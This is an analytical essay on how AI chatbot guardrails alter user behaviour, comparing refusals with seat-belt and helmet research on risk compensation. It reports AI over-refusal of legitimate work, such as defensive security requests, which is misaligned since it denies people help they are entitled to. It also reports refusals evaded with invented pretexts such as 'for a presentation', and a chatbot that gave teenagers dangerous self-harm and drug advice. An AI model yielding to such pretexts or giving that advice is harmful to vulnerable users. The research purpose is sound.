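# When AI Safety Guardrails Change the Behaviour They Are Meant to Constrain

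## What does it mean for a guardrail to change the behaviour it constrains?

A guardrail is a rule, trained habit, filter or interface feature meant to prevent harm from the use of an AI system. Developers train some guardrails into the model, so that it declines certain requests. Others operate outside the model, in software that scans messages or in screens that users have to click through. People who encounter a guardrail may give up, rephrase, hide what they want, move to another system or stop paying attention, so a guardrail can work as designed and still fail to achieve its purpose.

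In a study published in August 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, posed as vulnerable teenagers and asked ChatGPT about drugs, extreme dieting and self-harm. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, reported for the Associated Press that when the chatbot refused, the researchers easily got the information anyway by claiming that it was "for a presentation" or for a friend. The refusal had worked as built, but it had not kept the information from the person asking. (Evasion was only part of the problem. In a larger run of 1,200 responses the group classed more than half as dangerous, and the chatbot often gave a warning and then answered in detail.)

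Users can also make the same move honestly. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, describe a user who asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, is refused, explains that they are taking a marketing course, and then gets useful help. They tested 14 models on 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose, with a language model playing the user. The models' first replies supplied between 10.5 and 37.6 per cent of the harmless information the user needed. In conversations where the simulated user explained the purpose, the figure rose to between 37.0 and 75.2 per cent. A guardrail must accept some explanations to let these users through, but people can then get past it by inventing one.

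### The kinds of guardrail

A refusal is a reply in which the system declines all or part of a request. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how 480 people judged chatbot replies, distinguishes bare refusals from refusals that give reasons, redirections to a safer related topic, and partial compliance, which means giving general information but leaving out details that someone could use to cause harm. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request.

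A referral directs the user to a person or service outside the conversation, such as a crisis line. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) audited chatbots' replies to users with suicidal thoughts and found that, after the user had turned down outside help, some chatbots urged it again in 2.6 per cent of replies and others in 99.9 per cent.

Reminders restate facts the user may have lost sight of, such as that the chatbot is not human. Warnings state a risk before or beside an answer. Monitoring means software or staff review conversations for signs of danger, which can lead to anything from a flag on the account to its closure. Age checks are meant to keep children out of some or all of a service, but they can be very weak. When O'Brien and Ortutay wrote, new ChatGPT users only had to enter a birthdate that made them at least 13.

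AI agents are systems that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages. An approval prompt pauses an agent until a person agrees to its next step. Developers commonly treat these prompts as a safeguard, but *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure, reports failures that an approval step would have missed.

Any of these can look like a success or a failure, depending on the measure. An output measure records what the system says or blocks, such as the percentage of dangerous test questions it refuses, while an outcome measure records what then happens to people. In the ChatGPT case, an output measure would have recorded a success at the first reply and a failure two messages later. Neither result would have shown whether a real teenager came to harm.

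### Three claims inside the word "paradox"

To call a guardrail paradoxical is to make one of three claims, and they differ a good deal in strength.

In the mildest case, people's responses undo part of a guardrail's direct benefit. The offset is the share they undo. Energy economists have long called the same ratio the rebound effect. If a 5 per cent gain in fuel efficiency cuts fuel use by only 2 per cent, drivers have undone 60 per cent of the saving. A guardrail with a 60 per cent offset still does good, but less than its designers expected.

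To show an offset, an evaluator needs to know how much harm the guardrail would have prevented if nobody had reacted and how much it did prevent. A log of blocked requests helps estimate the first figure but not the second, because the relevant behaviour comes after the block and often outside the conversation. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, traced how ChatGPT users revised their requests for stories. When they could link a prompt to an earlier version, that version was in a different conversation 94.2 per cent of the time, so an evaluator who studied each conversation separately would have missed nearly all of these links.

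Backfire is a much stronger claim. It means an offset above 100 per cent, so that harm is greater with the guardrail than without it. Examples of people getting round a guardrail cannot establish this, however many there are. If half of the people it blocks find a way through to the same harm and the other half give up, the guardrail has still prevented half of what it blocked. To show backfire, a researcher has to compare similar groups with and without the guardrail and count the targeted harm wherever it occurs, including on other companies' systems.

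Such results turn up in other fields. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* (Bavli, 2023) cites a programme for English teenagers aged 13 to 15 that aimed to reduce pregnancy, drug use and exclusion from school. Evaluators found more pregnancies among girls in the programme than among girls in the control group. Without the control group, they could not have separated the programme's effect from other influences on the teenagers.

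Public health researchers call a result like that a paradoxical effect. They distinguish it from what Bavli calls a harmful externality, where an intervention causes a kind of harm it was not meant to prevent. His example is the painkiller Vioxx, which relieved pain but raised the risk of heart attacks. This is a side effect, and it is the remaining claim people make about guardrails. A filter that stopped every request for help with hacking would have an offset of zero, but it might have the serious side effect of leaving a hospital's security staff without help during an attack.

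To find evidence of a side effect, evaluators have to measure something the guardrail was not meant to change, which they seldom do unless they already suspect a problem. Weighing a side effect also requires a value judgement because, unlike an offset, it is a different kind of effect from the guardrail's benefit. Two people who agree on all the facts may still weigh the two differently.

### Six ways people respond

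Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected. A user who believes that a chatbot filters out bad medical advice may stop checking the advice that gets through. Evidence of this would be a drop in care, such as fewer second opinions, among users who know about the guardrail but not among those who don't. The idea is best known from road safety, where the economist Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that riskier driving had cancelled the gains from car safety rules, though his claim is disputed.

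Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that one feels somebody is taking away. A user with only a passing interest in a topic may press for it once the system has declined. The sign of reactance is that people who have been refused ask for the forbidden thing more often, or more heatedly, than similar people who have not. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeated the same refusal word for word, users escalated or left. Escalation alone is weak evidence of reactance, though, because a person who simply needs an answer will also ask again.

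Concealment means hiding or relabelling a purpose or state of mind so that the guardrail does not respond. Some users invent a presentation to justify a request, and some users in distress learn which words bring up the crisis line and avoid them. In chat logs, the signs are a request repeated soon after a refusal with a new stated purpose, or a sudden drop in trigger words without a matching improvement in how users are doing. The logs cannot show whether the new purpose is true.

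Harmless users have reasons to conceal as well. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that student teams made to language models while defending computer networks in a sanctioned competition. The models refused 21.8 per cent of the requests that mentioned the student's authorised role and 11.6 per cent of those that did not. When the researchers reworded the requests that mentioned the role to leave it out, refusals fell to 13.7 per cent. A student who noticed this pattern would learn to say less about what they were doing, and the guardrail would then have less information to tell defenders from attackers.

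Displacement occurs when a blocked activity moves to another system, place or time. The user may take the request to a model with fewer restrictions, or bring it back to the same model the next day. A fall in the activity on the guarded system together with a rise elsewhere would reveal displacement, but the company that runs the guarded system usually sees only the fall. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that the same happens with AI regulation in general, as harm appears to shrink in the regulated area while it grows where nobody is monitoring.

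Habituation means that people respond less to a warning or prompt because they have seen it many times. A programmer who has approved two hundred harmless commands from an agent may approve the next one unread. People who are habituating click faster and agree more often as the number of prompts grows, whatever the prompts contain. Evaluators can test for it directly by planting a step that nobody should approve.

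Users who lose trust in a system stop believing its warnings and answers, or stop using it. They may see a single refusal as caution, but repeated refusals can look like incompetence. If so, fewer users should return, and ratings should fall even for answers the guardrail didn't change. The evidence so far is narrower. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 599 people, found that participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Participants also gave a system no extra credit for its answers when it sometimes refused. The refusals cited lack of knowledge rather than danger, so the findings may not apply to safety refusals.

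Several of these responses look the same to the company. Flagged messages would drop if users lost interest in the harmful activity, but also if they learned to hide it or went elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of an offset

A small model shows how the pieces combine. Suppose that without a guardrail the harmful requests sent to some system cause one unit of harm in total. The guardrail blocks a share *b* of them, and the remaining 1 − *b* go through and do their harm as before. Of the people it blocks, a share *d* disguise the request and succeed with probability *s*. A share *m* move to another system, where the harm is *r* times as large. The rest give up. Harm relative to having no guardrail is then

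(1 − *b*) + *b*(*ds* + *mr*)

The guardrail's direct benefit is *b*. People's responses add back *b*(*ds* + *mr*) of the harm, so the offset, as a share of the direct benefit, is *ds* + *mr*. The net reduction in harm is *b*(1 − *ds* − *mr*).

Here are two cases. The numbers are invented, and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| | Mild response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests blocked (*b*) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
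| Share of blocked users who disguise the request (*d*) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the disguise works (*s*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of blocked users who move elsewhere (*m*) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Relative harm on the other system (*r*) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Offset (*ds* + *mr*) | 46% | 111% |
| Harm relative to no guardrail | 0.514 | 1.099 |

With the mild response, disguise restores 10 per cent of the blocked harm and displacement restores 36 per cent, so harm falls by about 49 per cent. With the strong response, harm rises by about 10 per cent. The output measure is the same in both cases, because the guardrail stops 90 per cent of harmful requests. A reader could easily take that figure to mean that harm had fallen by 90 per cent.

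The difference comes mainly from *m* and *r*. Disguise alone can never make a guardrail backfire in this model, because a disguised request that succeeds does only the harm it would have done anyway. A guardrail backfires only if enough people move to a sufficiently more harmful system. With the strong response, this happens when *r* exceeds about 1.42. With the mild response, where only three in ten blocked users move, the other system would have to be more than three times as harmful. Anyone who claims that a guardrail backfires therefore needs to explain which systems people move to and what those systems provide. *r* would be above one for an unrestricted model that gives fuller instructions and below one for a weak model that gives poor ones.

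The share blocked cannot tip the result into backfire, since it only scales an effect whose sign the offset has already settled. Tightening a guardrail can still reduce its net benefit if the tightening itself drives more people to evade. A looser version that blocked 60 per cent of harmful requests with an offset of 10 per cent would cut harm by 54 per cent, which beats the 49 per cent of the stricter guardrail that met a mild response. (These figures are invented too.)

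Researchers can estimate *d* and *s* from real behaviour, but they can't get *m* or *r* from one company's logs. Deshmukh and colleagues found that, among sensitive story prompts, 17 per cent of those that followed a refusal were the same text sent again within two hours, compared with 8 per cent of those that followed any other reply. About 36 per cent of the prompts resent after a refusal got past it. For users who tried both ways, resending worked 28 per cent of the time in a new conversation and 7 per cent in the same one. Multiplying 17 per cent by 36 per cent suggests, very roughly, that plain repetition recovered 6 per cent of what the model had refused, though part of that would have happened without any refusal, because people resend prompts anyway. The figures come from older ChatGPT models and from fiction, much of it sexual, so they are weak evidence about dangerous requests,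 and they leave out reworded requests.

The model also treats every harmful request as equally harmful. If the most dangerous users are the most persistent, the share of harm that returns will be larger than the share of requests that return, so *d* and *m* should measure harm rather than count requests. The formula omits risk compensation, which adds harm outside the blocked requests, and deterrence, which works in the guardrail's favour by keeping some people from asking at all.

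The formula covers only harmful requests, so harm to users whom the guardrail blocks by mistake must be counted separately. Campbell and colleagues examined 2,390 legitimate requests, of which models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent. For requests about hardening a system against attack, the figure was 43.8 per cent. Mistaken refusals also matter more when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 requests in 10,000 are harmful, and that a guardrail blocks 90 per cent of these and 2 per cent of the others. It then stops 90 harmful requests and 198 harmless ones. After the 46 per cent offset from the mild case, the harm it prevents is equivalent to about 49 requests, while 198 people are wrongly turned away. The guardrail may still be well worth having if the harmful requests concern weapons and the harmless ones homework, but the offset alone is not enough to judge that.

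The people harmed by a guardrail's errors are often not the ones who adapt to it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a paper on safeguards against AI misuse in scholarly publishing, points out that sophisticated participants may learn to get round a control while ordinary users are still harmed by its errors. In that situation, the guardrail becomes less useful over time but does as much harm to harmless users as before.

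## How often do safety measures outside AI lose their benefit to changed behaviour?

AI companies rarely have data on how much harm remains after people react to a guardrail, but road safety researchers have such data for their measures. The US government has collected details of every fatal road crash since 1975. US states passed seat-belt laws in different years, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. In medicine, researchers have run trials and followed vaccinated and unvaccinated people for years. These fields give a better idea than AI research does of how much of a safety measure's benefit changed behaviour tends to offset.

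### Peltzman's argument

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required new cars to have seat belts, steering columns that absorb energy, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded dashboards, according to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without such devices. In his 1975 paper Peltzman objected that these estimates assumed people would drive a safer car the same way they had driven the old one. He argued that drivers trade safety against what he called "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and the like. A safer car lets them drive more intensely for the same risk, and he expected them to use some of the added safety that way.

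A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, works through a simple version. Let *x* be the risk of an accident, *y* the intensity of driving and *S* the safety of the car, with *y* = *Sx*. The driver likes intensity and dislikes risk, so let satisfaction be (1 − *x*)*y*. Substituting for *y* gives *Sx*(1 − *x*), which is greatest when *x* is one half, whatever the value of *S*. Now double *S* from 1 to 2. An engineer who assumes that intensity stays at 0.5 expects the risk to fall from 50 to 25 per cent. In the model the driver doubles the intensity instead, and the risk stays at 50 per cent. (The chapter uses unrealistically high risks to make its graphs readable.)

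The offset is complete here only because the formula chosen for satisfaction makes the best level of risk independent of *S*. A driver who gained little from going faster would keep most of the safety improvement. The theory therefore predicts that drivers will respond, but we need data to find out by how much.

Peltzman compared the actual death rate with his estimate of what it would have been without the rules. He concluded that the offsets were "virtually complete" and that regulation had not reduced highway deaths. His data over time suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. His data comparing different places did not show this pattern. His monograph from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, is more guarded and describes the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking.

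Other researchers soon challenged the statistics. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, adjusted the model to account for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed measures he considered distorting. The results then supported the view that regulation had reduced deaths. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that Peltzman's equations were unstable when reconstructed, and that his two kinds of data gave conflicting results about important factors. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no evidence of an offset.

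Peltzman has since called the paper "a primitive piece of work". He says in a Chicago Booth Review interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still defends the theory, and says his critics dispute the size of the response rather than its existence.

### The risk thermostat

The geographer John Adams made a broader claim in *Risky Business* (1999), which compares people to a heating system with a thermostat. Each person is willing to accept a certain amount of risk, which depends partly on the rewards. They judge how dangerous a situation is from their own accidents and other people's. If it seems less risky than they are willing to accept, they speed up or take less care, and if it seems riskier, they hold back. On this account, a driver who feels safer wearing a seat belt will drive less cautiously, which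 restores the earlier level of risk.

The main example in *Risk and Culture* (Adams, 2016) is Britain's seat-belt law of January 1983, which raised belt use from about 36 to 95 per cent almost at once. Adams writes that road deaths did not fall as they should have, and that the ratio of pedestrians and cyclists killed to belted car occupants killed jumped by 25 per cent.

That ratio is weak evidence, because it also rises when belts save lives. Leonard Evans, a General Motors researcher whom Adams quotes, estimated that the law cut deaths among drivers and front-seat passengers by 20 per cent. If occupant deaths fall by 20 per cent and pedestrian and cyclist deaths stay the same, the ratio rises by 25 per cent (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), even if nobody drives differently.

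Adams has better evidence from deaths outside the front seats. More pedestrians, cyclists and rear-seat passengers died in 1983, and over the law's three-year trial the Department of Transport cut its claim from 1,000 lives saved a year to a net 200. If changed driving explained the whole difference, the offset would be 80 per cent. But the first figure may have been too high, and there was no control group because the law was national. Even with an 80 per cent offset, the law would have saved a net 200 lives a year.

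Adams himself reports that British road deaths per vehicle kilometre fell by 96 per cent between 1950 and 2012, which is hard to reconcile with the thermostat theory's claim that drivers keep restoring the old level of risk. He suggests that attitudes may have changed, so that drivers now accept less risk. That may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because any result after a safety measure can be explained either by drivers compensating or by a change in the risk they accept.

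### What happened after US seat-belt laws

If seat belts make drivers careless, the clearest sign should be more deaths among people who are not in cars, since belts can affect them only by changing how others drive. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, looked for such an increase in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Earlier researchers had been misled because people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, which can make belts look as if they cause deaths. Cohen and Einav had data on belt use as well as on the laws, which helped them address this problem. They used the changes in belt use that followed from new laws, since the laws do not depend on a driver's own sense of danger.

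They estimated that each one-percentage-point rise in seat belt use saved 136 lives a year. They found no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They could reproduce some earlier findings of riskier driving, but the effect on people outside cars became statistically insignificant once they corrected for the reasons people wear belts.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Primary laws, which allow police to stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, were associated with a 5 to 9 per cent fall in deaths among vehicle occupants. The main models again showed no rise in deaths outside cars. But when populous states were given more weight, three of four versions showed a rise after a state upgraded from a weaker law to a primary one.

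In the period Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 vehicle occupants and 5,000 other people died on US roads each year. A 5 to 9 per cent cut in occupant deaths saves 1,750 to 3,150 lives a year, so deaths among the others would have to rise by 35 to 63 per cent to cancel the benefit. (The 5 to 9 per cent already accounts for any extra crashes that kill occupants.) Researchers would be unlikely to miss a rise that large in four decades of records. They could miss a rise of 5 per cent, or 250 deaths a year, which would offset roughly 8 to 14 per cent of the benefit. The evidence is therefore strong against backfire but much weaker against a small offset.

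A shortfall against official forecasts does not prove an offset either. Cohen and Einav calculated that raising national belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government expected 5,536. The deaths of people outside cars give little support for attributing the gap to risk compensation, in which belted drivers take less care. Forecasts can be wrong for other reasons, such as differences between the drivers who already wear belts and those who start when a law passes.

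The laws lost far more of their potential benefit because people ignored them. In states without a law, belt use averaged 30 per cent. A primary law raised it by about 22 percentage points. A secondary law, which let police fine only drivers they had stopped for something else, raised it by about 11. In a state that began at the average, nearly half of people would still have been unbelted under a primary law and about six in ten under a secondary one.

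### Helmets, vaccines, pills and masks

Outside road safety, the best-known case against risk compensation is *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau, 2020), an article in the medical journal *BMJ*. It examined systematic reviews of several protective measures that people had said encouraged risk-taking. It found no population-level evidence that they did, and described the theory as a dead horse that "now needs burying".

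One review of bicycle helmet research found "little to no support" for the idea that wearers ride more dangerously. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, an overview of earlier meta-analyses, describes a study that adjusted its estimate of helmets' benefit for possible risk compensation and got nearly the same result. Studies of how people ride are less consistent. Among those cited in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, one found that helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed, and another found that men, but not women, rode faster when wearing helmets.

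A laboratory study provides the most striking evidence for risk compensation. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, fitted people with an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those wearing the helmet took more risks in laboratory tests, although it could not protect them from anything there and the researchers had introduced it only as a mount. If the effect is real, people may respond to protection they are not thinking about. But taking more risks in a laboratory task may not translate into more injuries on the road.

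Other people might respond to a helmet too. Walker had earlier ridden a bicycle and reported that drivers passed closer when he wore a helmet. *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* re-analysed his data and found no link between wearing a helmet and close passes.

The HPV vaccine protects against a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer, and critics feared that vaccinated girls would take more sexual risks. A review of 20 studies, cited in the BMJ article, found no association between vaccination and riskier sexual behaviour. *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes*, a later review, concludes with moderate certainty that vaccination likely does not increase sexual activity, as measured by sexually transmitted infections. Some of the studies are very imprecise. In one comparison of 493 vaccinated and 905 unvaccinated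 girls, the chlamydia rate among the vaccinated girls was 0.68 times the rate among the unvaccinated, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 7.71.

*Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls* is harder to interpret. Condom use changed in the same way among vaccinated and unvaccinated girls, but vaccinated girls were more likely to have had sex, and the gap grew over time. Girls who expected to become sexually active may have been keener to get the vaccine, but this observational study cannot rule out that the vaccine had some influence.

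Trials are the usual remedy for this kind of doubt. Mantzari and colleagues note that risk compensation turns up more often in observational studies than in experiments, which they take as a sign of bias. For pre-exposure prophylaxis, a drug that prevents HIV infection, trials found no significant difference in other sexually transmitted infections between people given the drug and people given a placebo or nothing. But people in a placebo trial don't know whether they are protected. Both groups should feel equally safe, so even a large behavioural response might not show up as a difference between them. A test for risk compensation needs participants who know, or at least believe, that they are protected.

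The mask trials avoid that problem because people know when they are wearing a mask. Mantzari and colleagues found six randomised trials, covering 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents, that had also measured hand hygiene. Masks did not reduce hand washing in any of them. Three of the trials gave masks only to people who also received soap or sanitiser and instructions for using it, which could easily have hidden a drop in hand washing caused by the masks. In the two trials that tested masks alone, the mask groups reported washing their hands more often. None of the six trials measured whether mask wearers kept their distance from others.

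Mantzari and colleagues accept that some people compensate, and that drivers may partly compensate under some conditions. Their evidence counts strongly against the claim that these measures leave a population worse off, though it does not justify dismissing the possibility of compensation.

### When the activity moves or stops

Most of these studies provide little evidence about displacement, which is a different problem. A driver who dislikes seat belts cannot easily move to a road where crashes are harmless or the law does not apply, and a vaccine does not stop a girl from doing anything. In the offset formula, the share of people who move elsewhere is close to zero for such measures. It could be much higher for measures that block something people want. A police patrol may push drug dealing into the next street, a barrier on one bridge may send a suicidal person to another, and a limit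 on children's gaming time may lead them to borrow a parent's account.

People may also give up the activity altogether, which can make a dangerous situation look safe. Adams describes residential streets with fast traffic and good accident records, where parents forbid children to cross and old people are afraid to. He gives the same reason why about a third as many British children died on the roads in the late 1990s as in 1922, when there was hardly any traffic. He does not test this explanation against others, such as better medical care. Even so, accident counts don't measure what the children and old people lose when they can't cross the street.

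Peltzman found a similar loss in the regulation of medicines. Until 1962, the US Food and Drug Administration could keep a drug off the market only if it was unsafe. A new law then also required evidence that drugs worked. Projecting the earlier trend forward, Peltzman estimated that companies would have introduced about 40 new drugs a year without the law, compared with the 16 that appeared. By his estimate, at most a tenth of drugs were ineffective before the law, which may have halved that share. The loss came from companies introducing fewer drugs, not from evading the rule, and many of the missing drugs would presumably have helped patients. The estimate depends on the projected trend, but the loss he describes is the same kind of side effect as over-refusal.

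### When an offset is likely to be large

The Fraser Institute cites a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, after it required drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. Serious injuries almost disappeared, even though the number of accidents per race went up. Racing drivers responded more visibly than ordinary drivers in seat belts because they know exactly what protects them and win money by taking risks, while a commuter gets to work at about the same time whether or not they drive a little harder.

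The size of the offset also seems to depend on whether people can turn the protection into something they want. Better brakes let a driver go faster or follow more closely on every trip, whereas a seat belt helps only in a crash. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes a much older argument that drivers soon learn how quickly a car with better brakes can stop, and then leave only the same relative margin as before. Later studies, also cited by the Fraser Institute, found that drivers with anti-lock brakes tended to follow other cars more closely. These comparisons suggest that offsets are small when people barely notice a protection or gain little from trading away the added safety, although the helmet experiment is a reason not to rely too much on the first condition.

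Some AI guardrails resemble a seat belt in this respect. A filter that quietly removes bad medical advice still lets most users do what they came to do, and few would gain by taking more risk in response. Users who stop checking the answers do save time, so even here the offset need not be zero. A refusal is different because it blocks what the user asked for but, as Peltzman says of regulation, "doesn't take the basic incentive away".

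How much people lose by trying again matters most for guardrails of this kind. Many American drivers ignored primary seat-belt laws even though they risked a fine, whereas a person who resends a refused prompt usually risks nothing and loses a few seconds. At the 28 per cent success rate that Deshmukh and colleagues found for story prompts resent in a new conversation, at least one of four independent attempts would succeed 73 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since a model may refuse some prompts every time. Still, few safety measures outside AI let people test them so easily, and people can also switch to another AI system in a few clicks.

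A safety measure that delays someone for an hour may prevent harm if their wish to do something dangerous passes within that hour, even if they could have found a way round the measure the next day. A chatbot's refusal that they can get past in ten seconds gives them almost no time to change their mind. Suspending their account for an hour would give them more time, unless they opened another chatbot.

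## How do people react when a chatbot refuses?

After a chatbot refuses a request, most people don't try again in the same conversation. The best evidence comes from *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of chatbot logs recorded between 2023 and 2025. In the 13 samples large enough for precise estimates, models refused about 22,200 opening requests on subjects that were at least slightly sensitive. Users sent another message in about 3,000 of those conversations, or roughly one in seven.

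Some of the others would have left anyway. Many people also stop after getting an answer, and those who make risky requests tend to send fewer messages whatever the model does. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. In the logs of one GPT-4 model, ten conversations opened with the same request for a cartoon episode about a girl who hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and complied once. To isolate the effect of refusing, Kireyev compared what users did after refusals and after answers to near-identical prompts, and adjusted statistically for content where prompts had no close match.

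Each sample covered one model and one group of users. In seven samples, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment made a large difference. Among users of Koala, a small open model, refusals at first seemed to lower the chance of another message by 21 points, but the adjusted figure was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

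Most users who wrote again after a refusal still wanted the same thing. Excluding blank messages, 58 per cent repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20 per cent tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. After an answer, only 6.5 per cent did so. Because so few people wrote again, those who repeated or rephrased the request in the same conversation were at most about 8 per cent of everyone who was refused.

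People who leave a conversation may not have given up, however. Deshmukh and colleagues found that people often revise a prompt in a new conversation. Kireyev describes a user who opened two conversations with the same prompt in the same month, left the one in which the model refused and continued the other. His method counts the first as a user who left. The logs also don't include other companies' chatbots, so they can't be used to count how many people switched. And they come from free research sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, who may behave differently from ordinary customers.

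Refusals may also be a fairly small part of what annoys chatbot users. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which draws on the same two collections of logs, reports refusals in about 2.5 per cent of sampled replies from one and under 1 per cent from the other. Users gave feedback on poor answers more often than on refusals.

### What people think of different refusals

People dislike refusals, but the wording makes a large difference to how much. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng and colleagues had their 480 participants, all in the United States, judge eight chatbot replies each, or 3,840 pairs of question and reply in all. The questions looked innocent, and the researchers supplied a motive for each one. A participant who asked how to light a fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip, or might be planning a crime and expecting to burn the evidence. Everyone saw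 four full answers and one example of each of the four refusal styles. They rated each reply on scales from 1 to 7, with these average results:

| Reply | Satisfaction | Would use again | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
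| Bare refusal | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Compared with a full answer, a bare refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points. Partial compliance lowered it by 1.41 points, which is 59 per cent less, and its increase in frustration was 61 per cent smaller. Giving a reason for refusing helped much less than partial compliance, except on transparency.

The motive explained almost none of the variation in satisfaction or frustration. Even when participants rated how ethical a reply was, its style explained about 22 per cent of the variation and the motive only 0.04 per cent. Whether the reply matched what they expected mattered most. But people who like a reply will probably also say it matched their expectations, so this finding is less informative than it sounds. Participants were also playing a part, and the researchers couldn't check that they kept to it. Someone really planning a crime might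 react differently.

People seem to have been about 0.7 points less satisfied with a bare refusal when their motive was harmless than when it was harmful. Zheng and colleagues write that participants with harmful motives reacted worse to refusals, but the figures in their regression imply the opposite for bare refusals. In the regression, refusing someone with a harmless motive lowers satisfaction by 0.80 points because the refusal is a mistake, while the corresponding terms for someone with a harmful motive lower it by only 0.14. With partial compliance, satisfaction was almost the same in the two groups.

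The study measured ratings, not later behaviour. Participants could only predict whether they would use a chatbot again, and nobody checked whether those who met a bare refusal would have rephrased the question or gone elsewhere. The ratings also cannot show which reply is safest, since participants preferred full answers even when their motive was harmful. The results apply best to undeserved refusals, because the questions included some that few chatbots would refuse to answer, such as how vaccines work and what the benefits of a balanced diet are.

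Earlier experiments also found that people particularly dislike unexplained refusals. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one about things a model was unable to do and the other about things its policies forbade. Participants found brief, unexplained refusals the most frustrating, least useful and least appropriate. They generally liked replies that diverted them to something else.

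Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to the same prompt, show how strongly users prefer an answer to a refusal. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36 per cent of the time, and most of the rest were losses or ties in roughly equal numbers. Refusals that cited a technical limit, such as having no access to live data, won 16 per cent of the time. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8 per cent of the time, and only 4 per cent when the other model gave an ordinary answer. In that last case, voters already had an answer on the screen, so their votes don't show what they would have done without one.

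There is a little evidence that wording affects behaviour as well as opinions. Pasch found that longer ethical refusals won more votes, although people tend to favour longer replies in general. Kireyev found that short refusals by one GPT-4 model reduced further messages by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. Refusal length was not random, so the difference may partly reflect what users had asked for.

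### Does refusing make people push harder?

None of Kireyev's 13 samples clearly showed people writing back more often after refusals than after answers. Such an increase would be expected if reactance, the urge to restore a lost freedom, were the usual response to a refusal. The largest increase was 8 points, among users of GPT-3.5, but the margin of error ranged from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 22. Much of that increase came from individual users who sent the same prompts repeatedly.

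These results don't rule out reactance, because a user can also push harder by starting a new conversation. Users try tricks and pressure more often after refusals, but that doesn't establish reactance either, since a user who has already received an answer has little reason to try them.

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* used a language model to play the users, so it can't establish how people react to refusals. The simulated users escalated or left after repeated refusals, but the model had been instructed to become more heated during the conversation and end it in weary disengagement. The simulation is better evidence about the chatbots, some of which repeated a refusal word for word while the simulated user grew angrier.

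The strongest evidence for reactance comes from research on persuasion, much of it about health. Li and Shi (2025), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, combined 33 studies and found a correlation of 0.20 between forceful language and reactance, which psychologists measure as anger together with negative thoughts about the message. At that correlation, a person who reads a forceful message will show more reactance than a person who reads a mild one about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the wording made no difference.

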